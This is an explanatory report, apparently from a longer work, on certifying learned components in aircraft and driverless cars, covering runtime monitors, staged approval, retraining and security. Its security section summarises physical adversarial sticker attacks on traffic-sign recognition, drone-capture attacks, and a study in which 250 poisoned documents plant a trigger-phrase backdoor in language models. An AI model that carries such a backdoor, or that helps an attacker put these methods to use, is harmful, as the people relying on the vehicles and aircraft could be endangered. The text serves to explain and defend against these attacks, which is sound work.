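A monitor that cannot detect the network's errors may still be able to detect when errors are likely. It can check whether the aircraft is inside its operational design domain (ODD) and compare each image with the training data (out-of-distribution detection).

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested both with a drone that searches a landing site for people. Their ODD monitor took altitude, speed, camera angle and position from conventional sensors. The ODD included altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team flew the drone over mannequins twelve times, sometimes deliberately outside these limits, and labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand.

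| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

The ODD monitor therefore removed many of the errors with a few comparisons that an engineer could verify by the usual methods. But the network still missed 13% of the people inside the ODD, and a monitor that checks only the ODD accepts all the images in which it missed them.

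For the comparison with the training data, the team reduced each image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Checking each number separately can miss an odd combination, so they used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers usually vary together. Suppose that brightness and edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is

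√((1.5² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5) ÷ (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 1.5.

If brightness is 1.5 above average and edges are 1.5 below, the last term in the first bracket changes sign and the distance is 6.7. Each number is as ordinary as before, but very few training images had this combination.

On the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 in the comparison images, so a simple threshold would separate the two groups. The test covered only one severe defect on one flight, so it provides little evidence about milder blur or about snow, which can be bright and full of edges.

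The paper gives no false-alarm rate but describes the trade-off. A stricter threshold filters out more bad images and makes the network's remaining output more reliable, but also leaves the aircraft without a detector more often. Suppose, for example, that a monitor recognises 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. At ten images a second, an hour of flight produces 36,000 images. The monitor correctly flags about 34 of the 36 unfamiliar images but also flags about 1,800 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are therefore justified.

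Developers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. This removes isolated false alarms, but an unusual yet harmless view may last for minutes and still trigger a reaction. False alarms can also add risk. If the fallback is to abandon the landing, and each abandoned landing has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in an accident, ten false alarms per hour add a risk of 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour.

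A monitor also has to react early enough for the fallback to work. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes monitors that predict from a series of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. These monitors are also learned, which makes it harder to give them the assurance a monitor needs. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta refine an ODD and run its monitor before any flight, using a simulator that can produce rain, snow and fog.

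### When the aircraft cannot stop

A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. In the warning version of the detector, the system can switch off the symbols and tell the pilot, who then looks out as before. Whether pilots can take over so suddenly is a separate problem. In the steering version, flying straight on is dangerous if another aircraft is ahead, and turning is dangerous if it is to the side. To choose between them, the fallback needs to know where the other aircraft is, but it can no longer get that information from the detector.

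An independent sensor such as radar could supply it if its range is long enough. A light aircraft that flies at 60 m/s and banks at 30 degrees needs about 7.5 seconds to move 150 metres sideways. If another aircraft approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap closes by 900 metres in that time. Allowing two more seconds to detect the aircraft and roll into the turn, the fallback has to take over at a distance of at least

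120 × 9.5 = 1,140 metres.

If the radar reliably detects gliders only within 800 metres, no switching rule can guarantee that separation. The designer of a car with a short-range sensor can lower its speed limit, but an aeroplane can slow down only a little before it stalls.

Fallbacks for different dangers can also conflict. A climbing turn away from traffic may take a drone out of its permitted airspace, and turning back may bring it closer to the traffic. The developer then has to show that for every state in which the fallback may take over, there is an action that satisfies both limits. This requirement makes the set S smaller.

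If part of the ODD has no adequate fallback, the manufacturer can exclude that part from approved use. For example, it might allow automatic steering only in airspace where every aircraft must broadcast its position. This makes the system safer but excludes the gliders and small drones for which the camera was most useful.

### A correct program with the wrong threshold

Safety now depends on the monitor being correct, so the monitor needs at least the assurance that the learned component could not provide. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) distinguish validating the monitor's specification from verifying that the compiled program follows it.

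Engineers at NASA and elsewhere write monitors in Copilot, a language that describes streams of values over time. A compiler translates each monitor into C, a common programming language. For each translation, a tool called CopilotVerifier tries to prove that the C program gives the same outputs as the Copilot specification for the same inputs, step by step, and that the program cannot crash, or at least crashes only where the specification does. The generated programs contain no loops and use a fixed amount of memory, which makes these proofs far easier than proofs about a neural network.

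The tool found several errors in Copilot itself. In one, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for an input of zero in the translated program, but 0 in the specification. A monitor that used this function to decide whether an aircraft had crossed a boundary could have been wrong exactly at the boundary. The team finished the project in just under a year, so a project with an ordinary budget can afford this kind of proof. However, the proof compares the specification with an intermediate form of the program, so it doesn't cover the compiler's translation of that form into instructions for the aircraft's processor.

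The specification itself can still be wrong. Suppose a monitor correctly applies the rule "brake at 46.5 metres", but rain has reduced the available braking from 3 to 2 m/s². If the monitor reacts at exactly that distance, the vehicle covers 7.5 metres before the brakes take hold and has 39 metres left. It hits the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 2 × 39) ≈ 8.3 m/s,

or 30 km/h. Engineers still have to validate the threshold as they would any other requirement, but they can at least read it, discuss it and test it on a wet road.

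### How much credit do authorities give?

EASA's guidance includes monitors in two ways. First, it asks for systems that can check whether the learned component's inputs are inside the ODD, and whether its outputs are within their performance limits and sufficiently confident. Second, it has a separate set of objectives called AI safety risk mitigation. If the manufacturer judges the remaining risk unacceptable after completing the other assurance work, it has to add a dedicated layer of protection. According to Torens and colleagues, EASA expects this layer to disable the learned component when necessary and provide a recovery function, and expects the safety assessment to cover how independent the protections are.

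They add that it is unclear whether the learned component may be used again after a recovery. If it has to stay off for the rest of the flight, a single false alarm soon after take-off disables it for hours. If it may be used again, the manufacturer has to show that the switching is stable.

EASA's rule against using a system's architecture to lower a learned component's level also covers monitors, so the steering version of the detector stays at level A however good its monitor is. Conventional aviation has sometimes been more lenient, as in Sha's example of level C guidance software commanding a level A autopilot. Cofer described the goal of the ASTM practice in 2020 as getting the FAA to accept a monitor and architecture built to the standard as sufficient, so that the manufacturer could change the complex function without having the aircraft recertified.

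EASA's rule may be stricter than necessary for a system like the taxiing aircraft. GPS and a camera share few causes of failure, the aircraft can stop, and engineers can verify the monitor with existing methods. The rule is easier to defend for the detector that steers an aircraft. A manufacturer that wanted an exception would need a second sensor that detects gliders and drones from more than a kilometre away and does not fail in the same weather as the camera. The manufacturer would also need a fallback that works from every position where that sensor might trigger it.

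## How can approval be given in stages, and what if the software changes?

EASA does not currently accept learned components at levels A and B, so the detector's manufacturer is limited to the version that only warns the pilot. The manufacturer may hope that good experience with this version will later win approval for the version that steers. This is staged authorisation, in which approval starts with narrow use or low authority and widens as evidence accumulates. Aviation authorities plan mainly to raise a system's authority, from advising a pilot to acting alone. California's rules for driverless cars widen the use instead. The software does all the driving from the first road test, and the manufacturer earns permission first to remove the test driver and then to open the service to the public.

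### From a tone to a turn

EASA sorts uses of AI into four levels by what the system does and what people still have to do. The last column gives examples for the detector.

| Level | Who decides and acts | The detector at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information with no link to a decision | Software counts the aircraft in recordings after the flight |
| 1A | The system helps a person to notice things | A tone and a symbol |
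| 1B | The system also helps a person to choose, and the person acts | The display suggests a right turn |
| 2A, 2B | The system can choose and act, while a person oversees it and can override it | The autopilot turns, and the pilot can cancel the turn |
| 3A | The system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely | An uncrewed aircraft avoids traffic while someone on the ground watches |
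| 3B | The system has full authority, and nobody supervises it | The same aircraft with nobody watching |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on the harm a failure could cause. A drone that inspects crops over an empty field could have full authority and still endanger hardly anyone.

Manufacturers and authorities may also disagree about the AI level. Suppose the steering version starts its turn two seconds after it detects another aircraft. The pilot has a cancel button, but can hardly judge in two seconds whether the turn is right. A manufacturer that claims level 2 would have to show that the pilot can actually oversee the system.

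The steering version needs its own safety assessment and has to meet the objectives for its higher levels of authority and assurance, no matter how many hours the product has logged. EASA says it will revisit its limit on critical components once it has more experience with learned software, but does not say how much. Its guidance for level 3 is still a proposal.

The warning version can gather some of this experience in shadow mode, where a component runs without affecting the system's safety. The detector would record the turn it would have commanded while the pilot flies the aircraft. Herd and colleagues propose using such data as statistical evidence. The fleet of 200 aircraft assumed earlier would record 10,000 encounters a year, at one encounter every ten flight hours.

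These recordings are much less useful when the pilot does something different from what the software would have done. If the pilot turned right and the software would have turned left, the recording doesn't show what the camera would have seen after a left turn, or whether the software would then have switched to a different maneuver. Engineers have to simulate the rest of the encounter.

The FAA also wants to start with aircraft for which society accepts more risk than it does for scheduled passenger flights, such as experimental aircraft and small drones. On a small drone, even a system that could cause a loss of control may need only level D. Such projects can show which assurance methods work, but they provide much less evidence of how a detector trained for a drone near the ground would perform on an airliner.

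If the detector performs poorly in service, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, an order that requires owners to correct an unsafe condition. For the steering version, the directive could require owners to disable automatic turns and leave the tone and symbol working. The system would drop from level 2 to level 1, and the aircraft could keep flying.

### California's three permits

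California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 and summarised them in a press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table gives the main conditions for ordinary cars, with details from the testing rules in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

| Permit | What the manufacturer needs first | What the permit allows |
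|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble each intended ODD, a safety case, and cover for $5 million in damages | Road tests with a trained driver in the seat, without fares |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver, throughout the ODD, and a safety case that also covers remote operations and misuse | Road tests with nobody in the driver's seat, without fares |
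| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles of driverless testing, and a finding by the DMV that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Commercial use |

Lorries need 500,000 miles at each phase. Robotaxi companies also need permission from a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission.

Driving 50,000 miles provides little evidence about injury risk. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with twice that rate would have a 69% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with ten times that rate would have a 15% chance. These miles can reveal frequent faults, such as stopping for no reason, but most of the case for safety has to come from elsewhere.

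In California, the evidence for approval now comes mainly from the safety case. The state's first rules for driverless cars relied more on the manufacturer's word. According to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that the vehicle was safe. Under the new rules, the DMV reviews a description of the safety case covering at least 14 subjects and may consult outside experts. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so the DMV keeps wide discretion.

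The DMV has also changed what companies report. It used to collect reports of every "disengagement", meaning every time a vehicle left autonomous mode, so a cautious test driver who took over early made the software look worse. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Test drivers' takeovers now count only if a malfunction or degraded performance kept the system from driving reliably. This is a better measure of failure, but the manufacturer has to decide which takeovers qualify.

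Approval covers stated operating conditions. A manufacturer needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation or different days of operation. A manufacturer must drive at least 25,000 autonomous miles before applying for a driverless testing permit.

The DMV can also revoke a permit, or restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or permitted weather. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The California Teamsters, a trade union, have promised to challenge the rules in court.

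### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all three kinds of permit in 2023. On 2 October, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the Cruise car stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her another 20 feet.

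The car's fallback after a collision was to pull over. This is sensible after most collisions because it clears the road, but it was not safe in the state this car was in. A test programme would have to be very long to produce this situation by chance. Engineers could have found it beforehand by asking what happens if someone is under the car.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites misrepresentation of safety information and the cars' performance as reasons. The suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise had to meet the DMV's conditions before it could return. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, which put it back at the first stage.

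The DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging, and Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had sent the national road-safety agency a false report that omitted the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

This reversal worked in that the DMV took the driverless cars off the road within 22 days. But when an authority learns of failures mainly from the company, how quickly it can act depends on how honestly the company reports them. The same problem would arise if the aircraft detector's manufacturer alone examined its flight recordings.

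### What the UN has adopted

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation at the same session because countries belong to two different agreements. In some countries, authorities approve vehicle types before sale, while in others, such as the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

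Under the rules described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system for the product's whole life. It must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, a standard close to the one in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting the vehicle's performance after sale.

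The regulation relies more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a leader of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits learned software, since a manufacturer could train a system to pass a fixed test. It also means two approval authorities could judge similar evidence differently.

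UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. That seems too early for the numbered regulation, because governments normally have six months to object. Even once the rules are in force, each country still decides whether its traffic law allows driverless cars. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

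### A retrained network starts again

Each of these approvals covers the version of the system that was examined. Retraining the detector to find more gliders can make it worse at finding helicopters, and its overall score may not show the loss. If the old version found 9,800 of 10,000 aircraft and the new one finds 9,820, the new one may have detected 20 that the old one missed and lost none. It may also have detected 150 that the old one missed and lost 130 that the old one found, most of them helicopters.

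The manufacturer therefore cannot apply the old test results to the new weights, so the FAA wants each version assured again. Some of the work done for the old version remains valid, as the table shows for the detector.

| Evidence for the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and system requirements | Keep, if the system's function and conditions of use are the same |
| Tests of unchanged hardware and ordinary software | Keep, but measure timing again if the network's size changed |
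| Checks on the data | Repeat for the new images, including the separation of training and test sets |
| Results for accuracy, robustness and the generalisation gap | Repeat, with new test images if the old ones prompted the change |
| Comparison of the trained and installed networks | Repeat |
| Mathematical proofs about the network | Repeat, because they hold only for particular weights |
| A monitor that compares images with the training data | Rebuild and test, because the training data changed |
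| Flight hours without a failure | Count directly only for the old version |

The last row shows that frequent updates reduce the evidence available for each version. The 200 aircraft fly 100,000 hours a year. If the manufacturer updates the network once a year, each version can collect enough failure-free hours to support a limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. With monthly updates, each version collects about 8,300 hours, which support a limit of only 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. An assessor could give the earlier hours some weight if there were separate evidence that the new version is no worse.

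Postponing every update is also unsafe, because the old version keeps missing gliders. The FAA asks for assurance methods that are sufficient and proportionate for a revision, so that a small correction does not take as long as the first approval. Security patches raise the same conflict, with even less time to resolve it.

### Approving a change in advance

Medical-device makers in the United States can shorten the wait by describing future changes in a predetermined change control plan when they first apply for approval. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

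A plan has three parts, which describe the intended modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. The manufacturer still has to test every new version, but it does not need a new FDA review before each release if it followed the plan and the results met the plan's criteria.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) favours a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Typical changes are retraining the software to improve its accuracy or making it compatible with another model of scanner. The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn software that helps doctors read heart scans into software that diagnoses lung disease. If a change falls outside the plan, or a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer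 has to follow the ordinary rules to determine whether it needs a new application.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for future modifications.

A comparable plan for the aircraft detector might permit retraining with more images of aircraft types already in the ODD. It could require the retrained detector to find at least 95% of the aircraft in a new test set, with no significant drop in performance for any aircraft type. It would exclude night flying and automatic turns.

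Such criteria can prevent a gradual decline by comparing every update with the version that the authority originally approved. If the plan instead compared each update with the version before it, and allowed the share of aircraft found to fall by up to half a percentage point, ten updates could each pass and together lower that share from 98% to 93%.

### Monitoring the fleet

A detector can also become less safe while its weights stay the same, because conditions change, for example when new drones appear or an airline moves its aircraft to the coast. EASA therefore includes continuous safety assessment in its guidance. The manufacturer decides before approval which data to record. It then sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. Once the detector is in service, the manufacturer looks for worsening trends as well as individual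 incidents, and corrects the problems it finds. In its questions for other authorities, EASA lists data drift, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour among the things that monitoring should detect.

For the detector, the recordings might contain each alert with its image, the conditions in ODD terms, the software version, any monitor alarm, and the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The manufacturer can then measure how far away an aircraft is when the detector first marks it. If the average falls from 2.8 to 2.3 kilometres, something is wrong, even if the detector has not yet missed any aircraft. This check does not cover aircraft that broadcast no position, unless pilots report them.

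Checking each aircraft against the limit separately would waste time on needless investigations. Suppose the detector is allowed one false alarm per hour and actually gives 0.8. Each aircraft flies about 42 hours a month, so about 16 of the 200 will exceed the limit by chance in a month even if nothing has changed. The fleet's average is much steadier, so a rise to 0.85 would be a clear sign of a real change. But if four aircraft in a snowy region have three false alarms an hour, the average rises only to 0.84, so the manufacturer needs thresholds for groups of similar flights as well as for the whole fleet.

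Crossing a threshold should lead to an action chosen in advance. The manufacturer might investigate after a small rise, and after a large one exclude flights over snow from the ODD until a new version is ready. Without such a rule, a company under commercial pressure can keep explaining away bad figures.

### Why the detector may not learn in flight

The detector could in principle learn from each flight instead of waiting for updates. Engineers tried something similar long ago in adaptive flight control. When an aircraft flies twice as fast in the same air, the same movement of its control surfaces produces about four times the force. The controller therefore has to lower its gain, the factor that converts an error into a correction. If a gain of 2 suits the lower speed, about 0.5 suits the higher one. Designers usually calculate the gains in advance and store them in a table they can verify.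 An adaptive controller instead measures how the aircraft responds and adjusts its own gain.

One of the three X-15 rocket planes had an adaptive controller. On 15 November 1967, after a spin at high altitude, an oscillation kept the controller from lowering its gain as the air became denser. The aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. An electrical fault and Adams's confusion about his heading also contributed. In the 1980s, the engineer Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with mathematical proofs of stability could still become unstable if the real machine had small, fast effects that the proofs left out.

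Adaptation is attractive because no table can contain the right gains for damage that nobody foresaw. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adjusted the controls after simulated failures. NASA also commissioned Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT to study how to certify adaptive systems. Their study, published in 2015, identified a basic conflict between civil certification, which assumes that developers specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it enters service, and adaptive systems, which determine part of their behaviour afterwards.

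An aircraft detector that kept learning in flight might have to learn from the pilot's reactions, because nobody labels images during a flight. A pilot who has already seen a glider may ignore the alert, and the network would then learn to ignore gliders. After a day's flying, the 200 aircraft could contain 200 different networks. Their flight hours would no longer support a claim about any one version, and after an accident investigators would have to reconstruct the exact weights in use at the time.

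Nearly all current proposals cover only frozen models, which do not learn in service. EASA's latest proposal adds reinforcement learning, but developers can do this training in a simulator and freeze the result. The FAA suggests that if new rules allow a component to keep learning in service, they might require active monitoring or repeated certification. A monitor with a verified fallback could limit what a learning component does, but it could not guarantee that the component stays useful. The detector also lacks an adequate fallback.

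### Who bears the risk of the early stages?

Critics object that staged approval tests unproven systems on people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians. Before the Cruise crash, San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission to let driverless cars expand only in increments, and only after meeting safety requirements, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). Even a test driver offers limited protection. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its driver was looking at a phone.

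Supporters reply that some evidence can be gathered only in operation. Simulators contain the situations their designers thought of, and test tracks have no ordinary members of the public. Waymo had to drive many millions of miles before it could show that its cars cause fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Each argument is right about a different quantity, and the benchmark for injury crashes shows how they conflict. A car twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 0.2 extra injury crashes in 50,000 miles, too few for anyone to notice. In 5 million miles it would cause about 38, where human drivers would cause 19. The difference would then be clear, but only after 19 extra crashes. A small stage protects the public because it covers few miles, and for the same reason it reveals little about rare harm.

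The reply therefore does not justify using the public to discover dangers that the company could have found with a simulator, a test track or a careful hazard analysis, such as the danger of pulling over with a person under the car. It is more convincing when the remaining uncertainty is about rare events and the company expands in steps and must stop if crashes reach an agreed rate. The authority also needs direct access to the data.

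The objection is much weaker for a detector that only warns the pilot. The pilot is still supposed to look out for other aircraft, so the trial adds little risk as long as pilots do not come to rely on the tone. Meanwhile, the fleet collects its 10,000 encounters a year. In a trial of automatic turns, the first false detection would put the people in both aircraft at risk.

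## How can learned software be attacked, and what must be shown about its security?

A learned component's failure probability is an average over images that occur by chance. If the aircraft detector misses one aircraft in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet of 200 aircraft has 10,000 encounters a year, the operators can expect about one miss a year. But an attacker who finds a single image that the network gets wrong, and can present it to the camera at will, can make the network fail nearly every time.

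Security therefore depends much less on the average than on whether an attacker can find and produce any image that the network gets wrong. Ordinary tests show little about this, so a detector can have an excellent test record and still be easy to fool. As the earlier pixel arithmetic showed, a faint pattern aligned with the weights can have far more effect than random noise of the same strength.

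### What an attacker needs

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks manufacturers to consider three types of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What goes wrong | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A way to alter the scene or the image, and usually some knowledge of the network or a similar one | The network gives a wrong output for the altered input | In service |
| Poisoning | Access to the training images, their labels or the weights | The network misbehaves later, often only when a particular trigger appears | Development or an update |
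| Oracle (model probing) | A way to submit inputs and observe the outputs | The attacker learns how the network responds, and may be able to copy it | Usually in service, before another attack |

Model probing can be used to steal a manufacturer's intellectual property, and EASA warns that it also gives attackers insights that help them design more harmful attacks. Anyone who buys an aircraft detector can study it for months. The manufacturer can slow this down by having the product output only a tone and a symbol, without the network's confidence score.

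An attacker may not need the product to design an attack, because patterns that fool one network sometimes also fool another trained for the same task. Researchers have recently tested how often this happens with commercial products.

### Hidden signs and false signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They used publicly available networks to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' cameras. They tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and car, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

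This average doesn't describe any single combination, because the attack worked every time in two of them and never in the others. An attacker who can test the combinations beforehand would choose one of those two.

Wang and colleagues think a likely reason for the many failures is that the cars remember signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To create a false sign, it only has to succeed once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and they are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with a probability of

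0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%,

while a false sign that fools the car only 10% of the time succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Taking this memory into account cut the success rates of some attacks from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network completely.

False signs have succeeded much more often in tests. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images that people take for advertisements or graffiti but that cars recognise as traffic signs. Two commercial sign-recognition systems classified them as signs in 97% of runs, with ten passes per scenario. This fits the memory explanation, but the two studies also used different attack methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. In a simulation of the whole driving system, the false signs triggered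 needless emergency stops every time.

Cameras on aircraft are vulnerable too. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports a physical attack on drones that follow a target by camera. The attack tricked all three consumer drones tested into coming closer, and the researchers showed that an attacker could capture a drone this way.

The aircraft detector would probably be harder to fool at long range. At three kilometres, a light aircraft is only about 13 pixels wide, which leaves little room for a detailed pattern. An attacker's drone a few hundred metres away could show a much more detailed one. If the detector sounds its tone after a single confident detection, creating a false aircraft is easier than hiding a real one. A false aircraft distracts the pilot in the warning version, but in the steering version it makes the aircraft carrying the detector turn. Requiring several detections in a row makes it harder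 to create a false aircraft but easier to hide a real one.

### Poison in the training data

An attacker can poison training data without access to the aircraft. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much training data an attacker has to control. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They designed the documents to make a model write gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase.

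The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

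The figure of 250 applies to language models and one kind of attack, so it doesn't predict how many images would poison a camera-based detector. But the result weakens the argument that a very large data set protects a model by diluting the poison.

Suppose 250 poisoned images were enough to affect the detector, whose training set has 1,562,500 images. If inspectors examine a random 1% of the set, they will find an average of 2.5 poisoned images in their sample. The chance that they draw none is

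0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

Even if reviewers sample a few of the poisoned training images, these may look like ordinary labelling mistakes. A test on 10,000 clean images wouldn't help either, because a poisoned network can score as well as a clean one when no image contains the trigger. The statistical bounds on its error rate would be correct, but only for images without the trigger.

The manufacturer therefore has to protect the data before training, including data from suppliers. For the detector, suppliers could include the company that flies the cameras, the contractors who label the images, and the publisher of a pretrained network that the developers start from. In a guide to AI cybersecurity, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) says suppliers should be held to the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. It also calls for records of the data's origin and reliability.

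A valid digital signature shows that nobody has altered a file since the signer approved it, but an image poisoned before signing also gets a valid signature. The manufacturer therefore needs to protect each image from the time of collection and record every later change. Learning assurance already requires much of this record to find ordinary errors.

If the manufacturer discovers poisoned images only after training, further training on clean data may not repair the network. Souly and colleagues found that such training weakened one poisoning attack slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Removing the poisoned images and retraining from scratch is safer, but the manufacturer must then assure the new network.

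### How aviation assesses a threat

Aviation already has a security process for conventional systems. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024) explains that CS 25.1319, a specification EASA added for large aeroplanes in 2020, requires manufacturers and their suppliers to identify, assess and mitigate security risks. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes one means of compliance, which is to follow the process in the industry standard DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) and use two companion standards, one for detailed methods and one for security after entry into service.

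The detector's manufacturer would first describe the security environment, including what it assumes about other organisations. It might assume that airlines lock away the laptops that load software into aircraft. It would then list the assets, such as the weights and the camera link, and the paths by which an attacker could reach them. For each path, it would assess the safety consequences and how difficult the attack would be given the existing protection.

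The risk of an attack depends on its severity and its difficulty. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer adds protection, checks that it works and assesses the risk again, until every remaining risk is acceptable. The acceptable level depends on the product. For example, EASA says an attack with a major safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

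Engineers verify the protection through a combination of analysis, inspections, reviews and security-oriented robustness tests. Where necessary, they also test from an attacker's perspective. The manufacturer then writes instructions for keeping the protection effective in service, for instance by managing cryptographic keys. When operators report a problem, the manufacturer must consider whether an attack caused it. It must also assess threats that nobody foresaw at approval, and warn operators and the authority of any that are unacceptable.

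The difficulty of an attack is less stable than a hardware failure rate. An attack that needs a team of specialists one year may need only a free program the next, even though the aircraft hasn't changed.

This process also fits learned components imperfectly. It covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which clearly includes a forged software update. Whether it includes a pattern painted on a drone is debatable, because the attacker never touches an electronic interface. A poisoning attack may take place years before the aircraft is built, on a labelling contractor's computer.

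### EASA's three added objectives

EASA's concept paper addresses these gaps with three objectives for learned components. Under IS-01, the manufacturer identifies the security risks that could affect safety for each AI-based system and its data sets. These include threats specific to machine learning, such as the three attacks in the table. Under IS-02, the manufacturer documents how it will reduce those risks, and under IS-03, it shows that the protective measures work.

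EASA refers to a 2021 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, for suitable measures and notes that some of them match the objectives of learning assurance. For example, requiring two people to label every image catches careless mistakes and makes it harder for one dishonest contractor to poison the data.

IS-03 is probably the hardest of the three. EASA mentions STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning, which blends an image with several others and examines whether the network's output stays the same. An output that hardly changes suggests that a hidden trigger controls it. But before the detector enters service, this can work only if some of the images that engineers check contain the trigger.

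Evidence against evasion has a similar weakness. The manufacturer can report that hired experts attacked the detector and failed. But even 3,000 failed attempts wouldn't justify using the rule of three to conclude that at most one attack in 1,000 will succeed. The rule assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, whereas attackers will look for methods that the experts didn't try.

A published defence may not withstand later attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, and defeated six completely and one partially. New attacks can't overturn a correct proof of local robustness, but such proofs cover only small changes to an image, and a sticker or poster changes it far more.

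EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised measure has proved effective in all cases, and warns that the initial protection of a learned component may therefore degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. In response, it asks for designs that withstand unforeseen attacks, or at least fail safely and securely. The warning version of the detector can fail this way by removing its symbols and telling the pilot. Faster degradation is a much more serious problem for the steering version, which lacks an adequate fallback.

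### Part-IS and the organisations around the aircraft

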